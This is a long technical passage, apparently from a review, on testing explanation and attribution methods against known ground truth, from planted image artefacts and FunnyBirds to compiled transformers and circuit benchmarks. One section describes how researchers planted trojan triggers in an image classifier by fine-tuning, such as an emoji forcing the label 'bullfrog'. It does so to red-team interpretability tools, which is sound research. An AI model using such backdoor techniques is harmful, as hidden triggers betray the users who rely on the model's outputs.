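Researchers encountered this problem with graph neural networks, which classify networks of connected nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule. From 2019 they tested explanation methods by planting a small pattern in a random graph, such as a house-shaped group of nodes, and checking whether each method found it. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) objected to such tests in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* summarises their reasons.

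Suppose graphs of class 0 contain pattern A and graphs of class 1 contain pattern B. A network can answer "class 0" by default and switch to "class 1" whenever it finds B. It is always right and never uses A, so an attribution method that doesn't find A has made no mistake. A network may also need only part of a pattern, so a faithful explanation would cover only that part, and a badly trained network may use neither pattern. Scoring explanations against planted patterns can also reward a method that ignores the network. Listing a node's nearest neighbours, for example, can score well because the planted pattern often lies nearby. Faber and colleagues built three datasets to avoid these problems, and none of the methods they tried performed well on all three.

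The experimenter therefore has to show that the network uses the planted feature. One way is to add or remove the feature and see whether the output changes, as Gautam and colleagues did when they tested their stop-sign model on signs without the yellow square. Another is to arrange the data so that no network can be accurate without using the feature.

### Labels that only the mark can predict

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, arranged the data this way because they had found a flaw in earlier benchmarks. One placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and its creators held that a correct map should highlight only the background. But a network that Zhou and colleagues trained on the same data was accurate given either the background or the animal alone, so it was unclear which one a correct map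 should highlight. They raise a similar objection to Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. That benchmark counts high attribution as correct for an object that goes with a particular scene, but a network can classify the scene without using the object.

Their remedy is to break the link between the photograph and its label before planting anything. They keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A network that ignores the planted feature can then expect an accuracy of at most

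max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the new labels are coin flips, and the limit is 50%. The mark is added after relabeling, according to the new label.

For example, take 1,000 bird photographs that the network has not seen in training, and label each one A or B by tossing a coin. Stamp the mark on 95% of the A photographs and 5% of the B photographs, so that it agrees with the label 95% of the time. Plumage, pose and background now carry no information about the label. If the network's prediction follows the mark in a share q of the photographs, then

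expected accuracy = 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.90q

| Share of photographs where the prediction follows the mark | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% (the network ignores the mark) | 50% |
| 70% | 68% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 100% | 95% |

An accuracy reliably above 50% must therefore come from the mark. Testing enough photographs easily rules out luck. A network that guesses has about a 3% chance of getting at least 60% of 100 photographs right, but less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting at least 60% of 1,000 right. The photographs must be new because a network can memorise random labels for its training images, as Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 by shuffling the labels.

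High accuracy proves that the network uses the mark, but it doesn't quite prove that it uses nothing else. Suppose the score for A is 10 with the mark and −10 without it, plus up to 2 for yellow plumage. The mark decides every prediction, but a faithful map of the score still gives the plumage some credit. Zhou and colleagues expect almost all the attribution to fall on the planted feature when accuracy is nearly perfect. That may be slightly too strict, but a method that puts much of the attribution elsewhere would fail even with a small allowance for such effects.

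The network may also output B because the mark is missing. A correct map of an unmarked photograph then highlights the empty place where the mark would have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution over the whole region where any planted change could appear, in both marked and unmarked photographs.

### Scores on the relabelled data

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of several easily confused bird species. They trained 100 networks on pairs of species with randomly assigned labels. For each network, they planted one of five artefacts in one class: a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise. Seventy networks were more than 95% accurate, so they must have relied on the artefact. The researchers then measured what share of each attribution map fell in the artefact's region.

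SHAP did best of the five methods, ahead of the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME. On average it put 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. A perfect map would have put nearly 100% there, and an evenly spread one 40%. Results varied with the artefact, and the methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence decided the answer. The networks must have relied increasingly on the artefact as their accuracy rose during training, but only SHAP showed a consistent increase, and only for the watermark.

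The same procedure can test a built-in explanation without any attribution map. Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive ones and to "a" in the negative ones. A recurrent classifier with attention learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received an average of 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs. The recurrent encoder may have mixed information about the articles into the representations of neighbouring words, but the attention weights would still mislead anyone who wanted to know which words decided the label.

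Zhou and colleagues also tested *rationale models*, which select some words from a text and classify it from those words alone, so the prediction is guaranteed to depend only on the selected words. When all the articles were informative, the models selected them almost perfectly, with one exception. The researchers then made the articles informative in only one half of each review and chose those in the other half at random. The rationales still consisted almost entirely of articles, but they included uninformative ones and missed some informative ones, especially in a model trained by reinforcement learning. A reader would have got the wrong idea of which words mattered, even though the guarantee held.

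Zhou and colleagues recommend doing a "dry run" before analysing a real model. In a dry run, researchers train models that are certain to use a known feature and test whether the chosen method finds it. The checks on concept and prototype models lacked this calibration.

### Features nobody is looking for

A dry run tells the researcher where to look, but in practice the fault is usually unknown. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested both situations. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of a dataset, using x-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network relied on the planted signal, they took clean images that it had assigned to other classes and calculated

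spurious score = share of these images that switch to the planted class when the signal is added

They called a network "spurious" if this score was above 0.85 and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. This gave them models known to be faulty and models known to be sound in one specific respect, both of which are needed to estimate a tool's error rates.

When the researchers knew which signal to look for, the maps revealed the tag and the stripes but were less effective with the blur. When they had only clean images, the maps did not conclusively separate spurious networks from normal ones. This may not be a flaw in the maps, because a network that reacts to a tag may treat an untagged x-ray much as a normal network does. The attribution methods also tended to indicate that a normal network depended on the planted signal when it didn't, which is a clearer flaw.

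That finding is directly relevant to the bird maps, but it doesn't supply the missing number in Bayes' rule. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar the maps of normal and spurious networks were, not how often a map would lead someone to a wrong verdict. They also measured similarity with the structural similarity index, which Binder and colleagues criticised in the same year.

In one study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, judged whether a dog classifier was fit for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw different kinds of explanation or only the predictions. None of the explanations helped participants who had not been warned about spurious signals. Among those who had been warned, only a method that measures the influence of named concepts showed evidence of a benefit, and only for visible signals. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*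 (2022) proposes another way to measure detection of unknown signals and reaches a more favorable conclusion about some post-hoc methods.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve *trojans* in an ImageNet classifier. A trojan is a trigger that makes a network give a chosen wrong output. They planted the trojans by fine-tuning the classifier for two epochs on data that included a few altered or relabelled images. For instance, a smiley emoji anywhere in a picture made the network label it "bullfrog".

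| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | Smiley emoji → bullfrog | 92.0 to 98.0% |
| Visual style | Elephant-skin texture → ice cream | 82.0 to 100% |
| Object already in the photograph | Fork → cicada | 30.8 to 42.8% |

The bottom row shows the difference between the two kinds of ground truth. In the altered training data, a fork meant "cicada". On new photographs, the network followed that rule less than a third of the time, so an attribution method that ignored the fork would often have been right.

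Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on the pasted patches, where the evidence of use is strong. They gave each method an image containing the patch and measured how well the map correlated with the patch's outline. Most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector. The network might recognise the emoji from its eyes alone, so a perfect correlation may have been out of reach, but the same limit applied to the edge detector, which did not use the network at all. Seven methods that synthesise images to set off a trigger did better at helping people discover the trojans, and did not need to see the trigger first.

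### Birds with removable parts

With planted artefacts, researchers can test whether a map finds one important feature, but they learn little about whether it ranks several features correctly. Ranking matters when a model gives reasons such as "yellow wing" and "black cap" with different weights. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, created a dataset to test this. It contains 50 species of computer-drawn birds, each with a different combination of parts chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, which allow 2,592 combinations.

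Software draws every picture, so it can redraw the same scene without the bird's beak. In ordinary deletion tests, a grey or blurred patch may confuse a network that has never seen one. Hesse and colleagues avoided this by removing up to five random parts from the birds in half of the training images. If an incomplete bird could belong to several species, they counted all of them as correct. Because the network saw birds with missing parts during training, the change in its output when the beak is removed is better evidence of how much the beak mattered.

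Their *single deletion* score compares the explanation with these changes:

SD = ½ + (1/2N) × Σ ρ(part importances in the explanation, falls in the class score)

The sum runs over all N images. For each image, the software removes one part at a time and records how far the correct species' score falls. The rank correlation ρ is 1 if the explanation ranks the parts in the same order as the measured falls and −1 if it reverses the order. The formula rescales the average correlation so that 1 is perfect, 0.5 is what an unrelated ranking would get, and 0 is a complete reversal. The following example uses an invented bird.

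| Part | Importance in the map | Fall in the score when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tail | 40 | 6.0 |
| Wings | 25 | 2.0 |
| Beak | 20 | 3.5 |
| Eyes | 10 | 1.0 |
| Feet | 5 | 0.5 |

The map ranks the wings and the beak in the wrong order, which gives ρ = 0.9 and a single-deletion score of 0.95. Only the order matters, not the size of the numerical error.

Hesse and colleagues scored 24 combinations of a model and an explanation method. BagNet, which is interpretable by design, adds up evidence from image patches of 33 × 33 pixels. RISE hides random parts of an image and averages the effects. The overall score in the table also covers whether an explanation finds the relevant parts and changes appropriately with the species it is meant to explain.

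| Model | Explanation | Single deletion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Built-in | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| B-cos network | Built-in | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Vision transformer | RISE | 0.79 | 0.77 |

BagNet had the best overall score, perhaps because it processes parts of the image almost independently, as an attribution map implies. The B-cos network beat Integrated Gradients on a comparable ResNet-50 by only 0.01 overall, and retraining the same model could shift this score by up to 0.04 in the cases Hesse and colleagues checked. Its lead on single deletion is more convincing. But the B-cos network and the ResNet-50 are different models, so part of the difference may come from how easy each is to explain. Grad-CAM scored 0.55 on one ordinary network and 0.75 on another,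 which shows how large that effect can be.

Single deletion, like older deletion tests that remove one region at a time, can miss parts that duplicate each other. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test treats a model as if it processed each part separately, a simplification they believe most attribution maps share.

### ProtoPNet's wrong score

ProtoPNet did very badly at first, with a single-deletion score of 0.24. Hesse and colleagues saw this as consistent with earlier evidence that its similarities do not make sense to people. They also examined 1,000 patches that the model had matched to prototypes. Only 51% touched the same body part as their prototype, 26.3% touched none of the five parts, and 18.5% contained four or five of them.

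The score of 0.24 should have raised suspicion, because an explanation unrelated to the model would have scored about 0.5. A score of 0.24 corresponds to an average correlation of −0.52, so ProtoPNet seemed to rank the parts in roughly reverse order. In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) found an error in the published code. They corrected it and reported the new results in an erratum.

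Opłatek and colleagues also questioned how the benchmark had turned ProtoPNet's explanation into numbers. Hesse and colleagues drew a box around each matched region and filled it with the highest similarity, multiplied by the prototype's weight for the species. A box can cover the whole bird even when the match is on the tail. In one example, this gave the eyes an importance of 333 when the value should have been zero. Opłatek and colleagues instead multiplied each full similarity map by the prototype's weight and added up the maps.

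| Measure (1 is best) | Boxes, with the code error | Boxes, corrected | Similarity maps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Highlights the right parts for each species | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Leaves out unimportant parts | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Covers a set of parts that identifies the species | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Prediction survives on the highlighted parts | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
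| Prediction changes without the highlighted parts | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With similarity maps, ProtoPNet's single-deletion score is higher than any other combination's in the 2023 results. Before the correction, its score was the lowest among the explanations that rank the parts. ProtoPNet is still weak at highlighting the right parts for each species, where the B-cos network scored 0.89 and BagNet 0.99.

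The last two columns of the table describe the same model, with the same similarities and weights. The scores differ because the columns use different methods, boxes and similarity maps, to convert those similarities and weights into an importance for each body part. Boxes do better on three of the measures because a large box is likely to include whatever matters, and similarity maps do better on the other three. Converting a built-in explanation into a heatmap therefore adds an assumption, and a low score may be due to the conversion. Hesse and colleagues had warned that there may be no single correct way to do it.

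The count of 510 patches also depends on the boxes, and the erratum does not revise it. A misplaced box can miss the part the network matched, and an oversized one can overlap the right part by chance. The count is therefore better evidence about what users see than about what the network compares.

The good score for similarity maps is consistent with Xu-Darme and colleagues' finding that ProtoPNet's heatmaps missed important pixels. They tested the exact location of single prototypes, whereas single deletion tests the order of five body parts after adding up all the prototypes for a species. A blurry map can get that order right and still be a poor guide to what one prototype responds to.

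### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

In 2026, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* extended the FunnyBirds approach to other kinds of data. It reduces the birds to black-and-white silhouettes and then turns each outline into a time series by recording its distance from the centre, point by point. In both cases, the reference importance of a part is

importance = output for the complete bird − output without the part

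The experimenter measures the effect of each part directly, so the results describe the model being explained, however well or badly it performs. The time-series classifier's F1 score of only 0.63 is therefore not a problem here, though it would have been in a test that relied on accuracy to prove that the model used a feature.

Even when the ground truth is known, researchers must choose how to compare an attribution map with it, and on the silhouettes that choice changed the ranking of the methods. Integrated Gradients scored 0.380 and LIME 0.293 on overlap with the reference, where 1 is perfect. On a measure of how well a map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, LIME scored 0.932 and Integrated Gradients 0.510, barely better than chance. LIME first divides the image into segments, so it separates the bird from the background easily, but it did not give the right amount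 of credit to each part.

The experiment on tables appears to have a clear winner. Each row has three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/100, and a network predicts whether a formula based on them exceeds a threshold. A feature's reference importance is the change in output when its value drops by one step.

| Method | Overlap with the reference |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 |
| LORE (based on local rules) | 0.784 |
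| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

But for such a small step,

output(x) − output(x − 1/100) ≈ (1/100) × gradient

The reference is almost the same as the gradient, so the gradient method was almost certain to score well. Integrated Gradients measures the change from a baseline of zero, so its lower score mainly shows that it measures something different. If the reference had been the effect of setting a feature to zero, the methods might have ranked differently. An intervention on synthetic data gives a correct answer only to the particular question that someone has chosen to ask.

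### Do the results carry over to natural data?

When Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic scenes, with real backgrounds and textured parts, their measurements hardly changed. They also note that their results agree with several earlier findings on photographs. This is encouraging, but one of those agreements concerned ProtoPNet's poor correctness score, which turned out to result from a programming error. Hesse and colleagues recommend using the dataset alongside tests on natural images, and the 2026 framework's results are likewise presented as a complement to evaluation in real applications.

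The evidence from graph networks is less encouraging. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* describes a 2023 benchmark in which the SubgraphX method did best on generated graphs, while gradient methods did best on three real datasets. In a 2022 comparison, simple baselines that ignore the network almost always beat the specialised methods on the older synthetic graphs. The same study used ten real datasets to draw up a guide to choosing a method, but the method that did best on a new dataset was not among those recommended. Another study found that the best method varied between synthetic datasets and depended strongly on the network's architecture. If rankings vary that much among synthetic datasets, a ranking from one of them is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on photographs.

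*B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) tries to narrow the gap by using real molecules and tasks where the reason for each label is known. It finds limitations in existing explanation methods for graph networks on these tasks too. The original difficulty remains, though, because the chemical reason for a label is ground truth about the data, and a network may have found another way to predict the label.

Failures on planted features probably carry over to other networks better than successes do. If a method misses an emoji that reliably controls the output, we can't assume it works on every network, however well it does on bird photographs. A method that finds the emoji may still miss a subtler shortcut, and Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn trojans especially strongly. Their technique does help results carry over, because they planted the triggers in an existing classifier, which lost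 only 2.9 percentage points of accuracy. A researcher could plant a mark in the concept predictor under examination in the same way, and test the maps on a network that has otherwise changed little.

This would show how often the maps miss a real fault. To learn how often they raise a false alarm about "yellow wing", the researcher needs a predictor that is known to use only the wing. The FunnyBirds species would not provide one, because they include only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations, and the tail and beak together often reveal which wings a bird has. A concept predictor trained on them could take the same kind of shortcut as in the playing-card study with fixed hands. Sampling every part independently would remove that shortcut. If the lighting were also held constant, the rest of the bird would carry no information about the wing, and a predictor could be accurate only by using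 the wing itself. We still wouldn't know how the predictor worked internally, as we would with a model compiled from a written program, but a map that spread most of its attribution over the whole bird would very probably be wrong.

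## Can models whose mechanism is known supply the ground truth?

A researcher who can read every step of a model doesn't need to infer from the data which features it uses. The linear model y = 3x₁ − 2x₂ is readable in this sense, because the formula contains every step from the raw inputs to the output. If an attribution method gives a nonzero score to a third feature, the method is wrong. A deep prototype network such as ProtoPNet, which Amorim and colleagues used as a standard, doesn't qualify, because nobody can read the convolutional network that its similarity scores depend on.

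Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, argues for taking the ground truth from interpretable models. The blame problem is the ambiguity described earlier, where either the explanation or the model could be at fault. In one example, the designers of a synthetic dataset with four clusters made the horizontal feature irrelevant to one cluster. A network trained on the data still used that feature to separate the cluster from its neighbour, so an attribution method that described the network correctly would have scored badly.

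The paper finds the same uncertainty in deletion tests, randomisation tests and human judgement. Its case against deletion tests is less convincing. It describes a network that still recognises a bird with the body deleted from the picture, and attributes this to the network being an inaccurate oracle. But a network is always an accurate oracle for its own output. If the prediction stays the same without the body, the rest of the picture must be enough to produce it, although the usual doubts about altered pictures remain.

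### Three correct answers for one formula

Even a linear model has no single correct attribution. One example is y = 3x₁ − 2x₂ at the input (1, 0), when the average input is (0.5, 0.5).

| What the score measures | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in y per unit of the feature (weight) | 3 | −2 |
| Amount the feature adds to y (contribution) | 3 | 0 |
| Amount it adds compared with the average input | 1.5 | 1 |

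The gradient gives the top row, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the middle row, and SHAP gives the bottom row if it uses the average input for comparison. A benchmark that takes the contributions as its reference will find an error in the gradient. Measured by cosine distance, which is 0 for scores that point in the same direction and 1 for unrelated ones, the error is

1 − (3 × 3 + (−2) × 0) / (√13 × 3) = 0.17

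The choice of reference produces all of this error.

Akhavan Rahnama prefers contributions and criticises benchmarks that use the weights, because the weights are the same for every input. That is a good reason to use contributions to find what made up a particular output, but the weights are more useful for checking locality. At (1, 0), x₂ contributes nothing, but raising it to 1 would lower y by 2. Likewise, a pixel outside the wing could contribute nothing to a yellow-wing score in one photograph, even though changing that pixel could change the score.

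Logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no predictions, also requires choosing which output to explain, because its contributions add up to the logarithm of the odds rather than the probability that users usually see.

### Tests on rules and additive models

In 2021 Riccardo Guidotti proposed testing explanation methods on classifiers written as rules instead of on trained networks. For classifiers defined by a formula, he used the derivative of the formula at the nearest point on the decision boundary as the reference. For a linear formula, this gives the weights. The blame problem doesn't arise as long as the formula itself is the model. According to *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, rule-based classifiers can test only methods that work from inputs and outputs, such as LIME, and not methods that need a network's internals, such as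 relevance propagation.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models that add up separate functions of a few features each. For example, F = 2x₁ + x₂x₃ at (1, 2, 3) is 2 + 6 = 8. The 6 has no unique split between x₂ and x₃, so they add a method's scores for those two features and compare the total with 6. Scores of (2, 3, 3) and (2, 6, 0) both pass.

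They also first convert each method's scores into contributions. For SHAP, they add back the average contribution, which turns the 1.5 and 1 in the linear example into 3 and 0. For LIME, they multiply the coefficients of its linear model by the feature values.

On 2,000 randomly generated formulas, SHAP came closest to the true contributions, and every method's error grew with the number of features and interactions. LIME failed to explain many of the formulas. Carmichael and Scheirer then trained two kinds of additive model on real data. One fits a smooth curve to each part of the sum, and the other uses a separate small neural network for each part. Nobody can interpret these networks, but the comparison requires only each network's input features and output, which the researchers know. The table gives the average cosine distance from the true contributions.

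| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Networks | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS) | Curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS) | Networks | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Home-equity credit (FICO) | Curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| Home-equity credit (FICO) | Networks | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional networks | 0.253 | 0.049 |

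SHAP's lead is less informative than it looks because, in an additive model, the exact SHAP scores for each group of features sum to that group's contribution minus its average. After the conversion, they therefore match the reference by algebra, and SHAP's remaining error comes only from approximating the exact scores by sampling. LIME doesn't have this advantage. For example, if one part of the sum is x² and x is 3, a linear fit close to that point has a slope of 6, and 6 × 3 = 18 is twice the true contribution of 9. The slope may still accurately describe how the model responds to small changes.

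Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that we should not expect a method that does badly on such simple models to do well on ordinary networks. Their results make this less certain, because LIME did much worse on the smooth curves than on the additive networks in all three tabular datasets.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

To test methods that use gradients or internal activations, researchers need a neural network with a known mechanism. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) builds one by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer, without training.

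One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the text "xacx", it works in two steps:

is_x = 1, 0, 0, 1

fraction so far = 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4

The compiler turns the letter-by-letter comparison into a feed-forward layer and the averaging into an attention layer. The transformer carries 14 numbers for each letter. Twelve encode the input, one holds is_x, and one holds the fraction. A researcher therefore knows what each layer computes and where the network stores each result.

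Even so, an attribution map of this network depends on how attribution is defined. If the researcher replaces one letter of "xacx" at a time with "c", only the two x's affect the final fraction. Replacing "a" with "x" instead raises the fraction from 2/4 to 3/4, so "a" matters too.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to reconstruct programs from their compiled transformer weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. Functional equivalence is weaker evidence about the mechanism than an exact match, because two programs can give the same answers through different steps.

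The known mechanism is also easy to lose. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by compressing their activations into fewer dimensions. A compressed network for sorting was still almost perfectly accurate, but the original program no longer described it exactly. Its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the uncompressed network, and it seemed to store each item's target position as a single number instead of switching on one of several units.

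### Training a network to follow a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) try to keep the mechanism fixed while letting training choose the weights. They assign each step of a program to a component of a new transformer, such as an attention head, and train the transformer to respond to interventions as the program does.

In the letter-counting program, suppose the input is "xacx" and the researchers replace the value of is_x with its value from "caac". Because "caac" contains no x, the program's final fraction falls from 2/4 to 0. The transformer must also output 0 when they make the same swap in the component assigned to is_x. If they swap a component that has no role in the program, the output must stay at 2/4. When Gupta and colleagues left out this second requirement, components outside the intended circuit affected the output.

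They built 86 such models, 85 from compiled programs and one from a circuit that other researchers proposed for a language task. The main models reached 100% on both requirements in validation. In the letter-counting example, the weights were distributed much like those of a normally trained transformer, while most of the compiled model's weights are zero.

The mechanism is only partly known, because the researchers know the role of each head or layer but not how it performs that role internally. Which components appear to matter also depends on the kind of intervention. Replacing activations with their averages affected the output only for components in the circuit, but setting them to zero also affected it for some components outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, though they note that researchers widely regard setting activations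 to zero as unreliable.

They used 16 of the models to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and measures the effect, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on circuits that people had worked out by hand had not found a clear difference between them. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of changing each connection, did poorly, but a version with Integrated Gradients did about as well as ACDC.

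### Known circuits compared with real language models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, combined both kinds of test. They evaluated methods on four ordinary language models and on one transformer trained in the InterpBench manner. On the latter, they could check directly whether a method ranked the true connections above the others. The ordinary models have no known circuit, so the researchers kept only the connections that a method ranked highest, replaced the rest with activations from a different input, and calculated

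recovered share = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

Each term is the strength of the preference for the correct answer, and "nothing" means every connection was replaced. A share of 1 means the circuit behaves like the full model.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports both results for several methods. The model's task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. The middle column gives the probability that a true connection outranks a false one. The last column gives the gap between the recovered share and 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

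| Method | Known circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, activations from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP with Integrated Gradients on the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP with Integrated Gradients on the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

All the methods found much of the known circuit, which is evidence that attribution can recover a mechanism. But a method's performance on the known circuit did not predict its performance on GPT-2. EAP with average activations came second on the known circuit but was far behind the other EAP methods on GPT-2. This may be partly because the GPT-2 test replaces activations with those from another input, which suits methods that make the same replacement.

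Mueller and colleagues also tested whether methods can find where a model stores a particular variable. A method that learns the location from labelled interventions did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which supply the concepts in FaCT, were no better than the model's individual neurons.

In the 2025 shared task, three teams submitted eight new methods for finding circuits. Several improved on the earlier scores for ordinary models, but Arad and colleagues report no score for any of them on the known circuit. One method had an average recovered share of 2.43 on GPT-2, so its circuits pushed the answer towards the correct name more than twice as far as the full model did. Mueller and colleagues designed that measure to find components that help performance, so it gives high scores to circuits that outperform GPT-2, even though such circuits are wrong as descriptions of the model.

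### When does a pass carry over?

Small models with known mechanisms are informative only as far as they resemble large trained networks, and they differ from them in several known ways. Compiled transformers have mostly zero weights and leave out layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations in ordinary transformers. They also give every variable its own dimensions, whereas large networks seem to store many features in overlapping dimensions, which is called *superposition*. A method that reads one dimension at a time could therefore work perfectly on a compiled model but mix up several concepts in a large one.

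InterpBench removes some of these differences, but its models are tiny and each runs a single algorithm. Gupta and colleagues did not use them to test sparse autoencoders because the models have too few features to show superposition.

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Gupta and colleagues similarly expect a method that fails on their models to fail on large ones. Their own results suggest an exception to this usually sensible assumption. The gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection, which could explain why plain EAP did badly. On GPT-2, however, one version of EAP produced some of the circuits closest to the full model's behaviour. A method can therefore fail because of how the test model was built.

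Gupta and colleagues checked for such differences directly by using ACDC to prune compiled, InterpBench and normally trained models for 11 tasks and comparing how accuracy changed. The InterpBench models behaved more like the normally trained ones than the compiled models did. This is the right kind of evidence, although the normally trained models, like the others, performed only one task each.

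These test models process short sequences of symbols, so they are even less like the bird classifiers, which process images with thousands of correlated pixels. A closer test would use an image network trained so that swapping the wing changes the yellow-wing score as a written rule predicts, and swapping anything else leaves the score unchanged.

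## Can interventions replace attribution maps?

If a yellow-wing score depends on the wing, changing the wing should change the score, and changing the background should not. A researcher can check this by editing the photograph and running the model again. This *intervention* measures how the model responds, so the result doesn't rely on an attribution method. But it tests only the effect of the particular edit, and a researcher can make the edit in three places.

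Editing the photograph tests the link from the image to the concept score. Editing the score, for example by changing yellow wing from 0.9 to 0, tests the link from the score to the label. Editing the network's internal activations shows which parts of the computation carry an effect. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the invented bird rule always responds correctly to a new yellow-wing score, even if the network computed that score from the beak.

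### Does the score depend on the right region?

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, measure locality in three ways. The first is a worst-case search, which keeps the pixels in a concept's region fixed and looks for values of all the other pixels that move the concept's score as far as possible:

adversarial measure = average over concepts of the largest |g(x′) − g(x)|, where x′ matches x inside the region

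They call this *locality leakage*, which is different from the leakage of extra information into a concept score. The second measure uses only real images and takes the largest difference in a concept's score between two images with the same true value for that concept. The third blacks out one region at a time. *Relevant masking* covers the concept's own region, *irrelevant masking* covers a non-overlapping region that belongs to another concept, and both record the average change in the score.

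For a controlled test, Raman and colleagues made artificial pictures with up to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The concepts name the shape at each position. The shapes are independent of each other, so a network has no shortcut to learn. A seven-layer concept predictor was perfectly accurate, but the search could still flip its scores completely, giving the maximum value of 1.000. Masking a concept's own shape moved the scores by 0.500, while masking another shape moved them by only 0.052.

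The value of 0.500 is what an ideal predictor would get. Suppose the "square" score is 1 for a square, 0 for a triangle and v when the shape is blacked out. If the two shapes are equally common, the average change is

½ × (1 − v) + ½ × v = ½

whatever v is. By the masking test, then, this model has nearly perfect locality, and by the adversarial test it has none.

Both results are correct. A network can ignore the other shapes in every ordinary picture and still react to a strange pattern of pixels that no triangle or square produces, because it was never trained to ignore that pattern. Someone worried about manipulation needs the search, because it shows what could influence the score. Masking comes closer to showing what does influence it, so it is the better way to explain why the model gave an ordinary photograph its score. If the search finds a large change, that change is real however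 the search found it, but a small change may only mean that the search missed a larger one.

The adversarial measure was hard to lower. It rose with the number of layers in these networks, even when Raman and colleagues held constant the number of weights or the input area that affects each unit, though fully connected networks did not show this pattern. Adversarial training left it between 0.6 and 0.9. The second measure was easier to improve, falling to 0.06 when the networks were trained on half of the available combinations of shapes instead of a quarter. This agrees with the playing-card experiments, where varied hands led the network to the right card. On photographs, training on half of the combinations gave 0.14, but this value is harder to interpret because two birds with yellow wings do not have identical wings, so part of the difference in score may come from inside the region.

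Raman and colleagues also tested two newer designs. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept as a vector instead of a single number, and ProbCBM represents it as a probability distribution over vectors. In COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, the concepts are objects such as bowls.

| Data | Model | Adversarial measure | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
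| Shapes | Standard | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | ProbCBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| Birds | Standard | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | CEM | – | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | ProbCBM | – | 0.008 | 0.007 |
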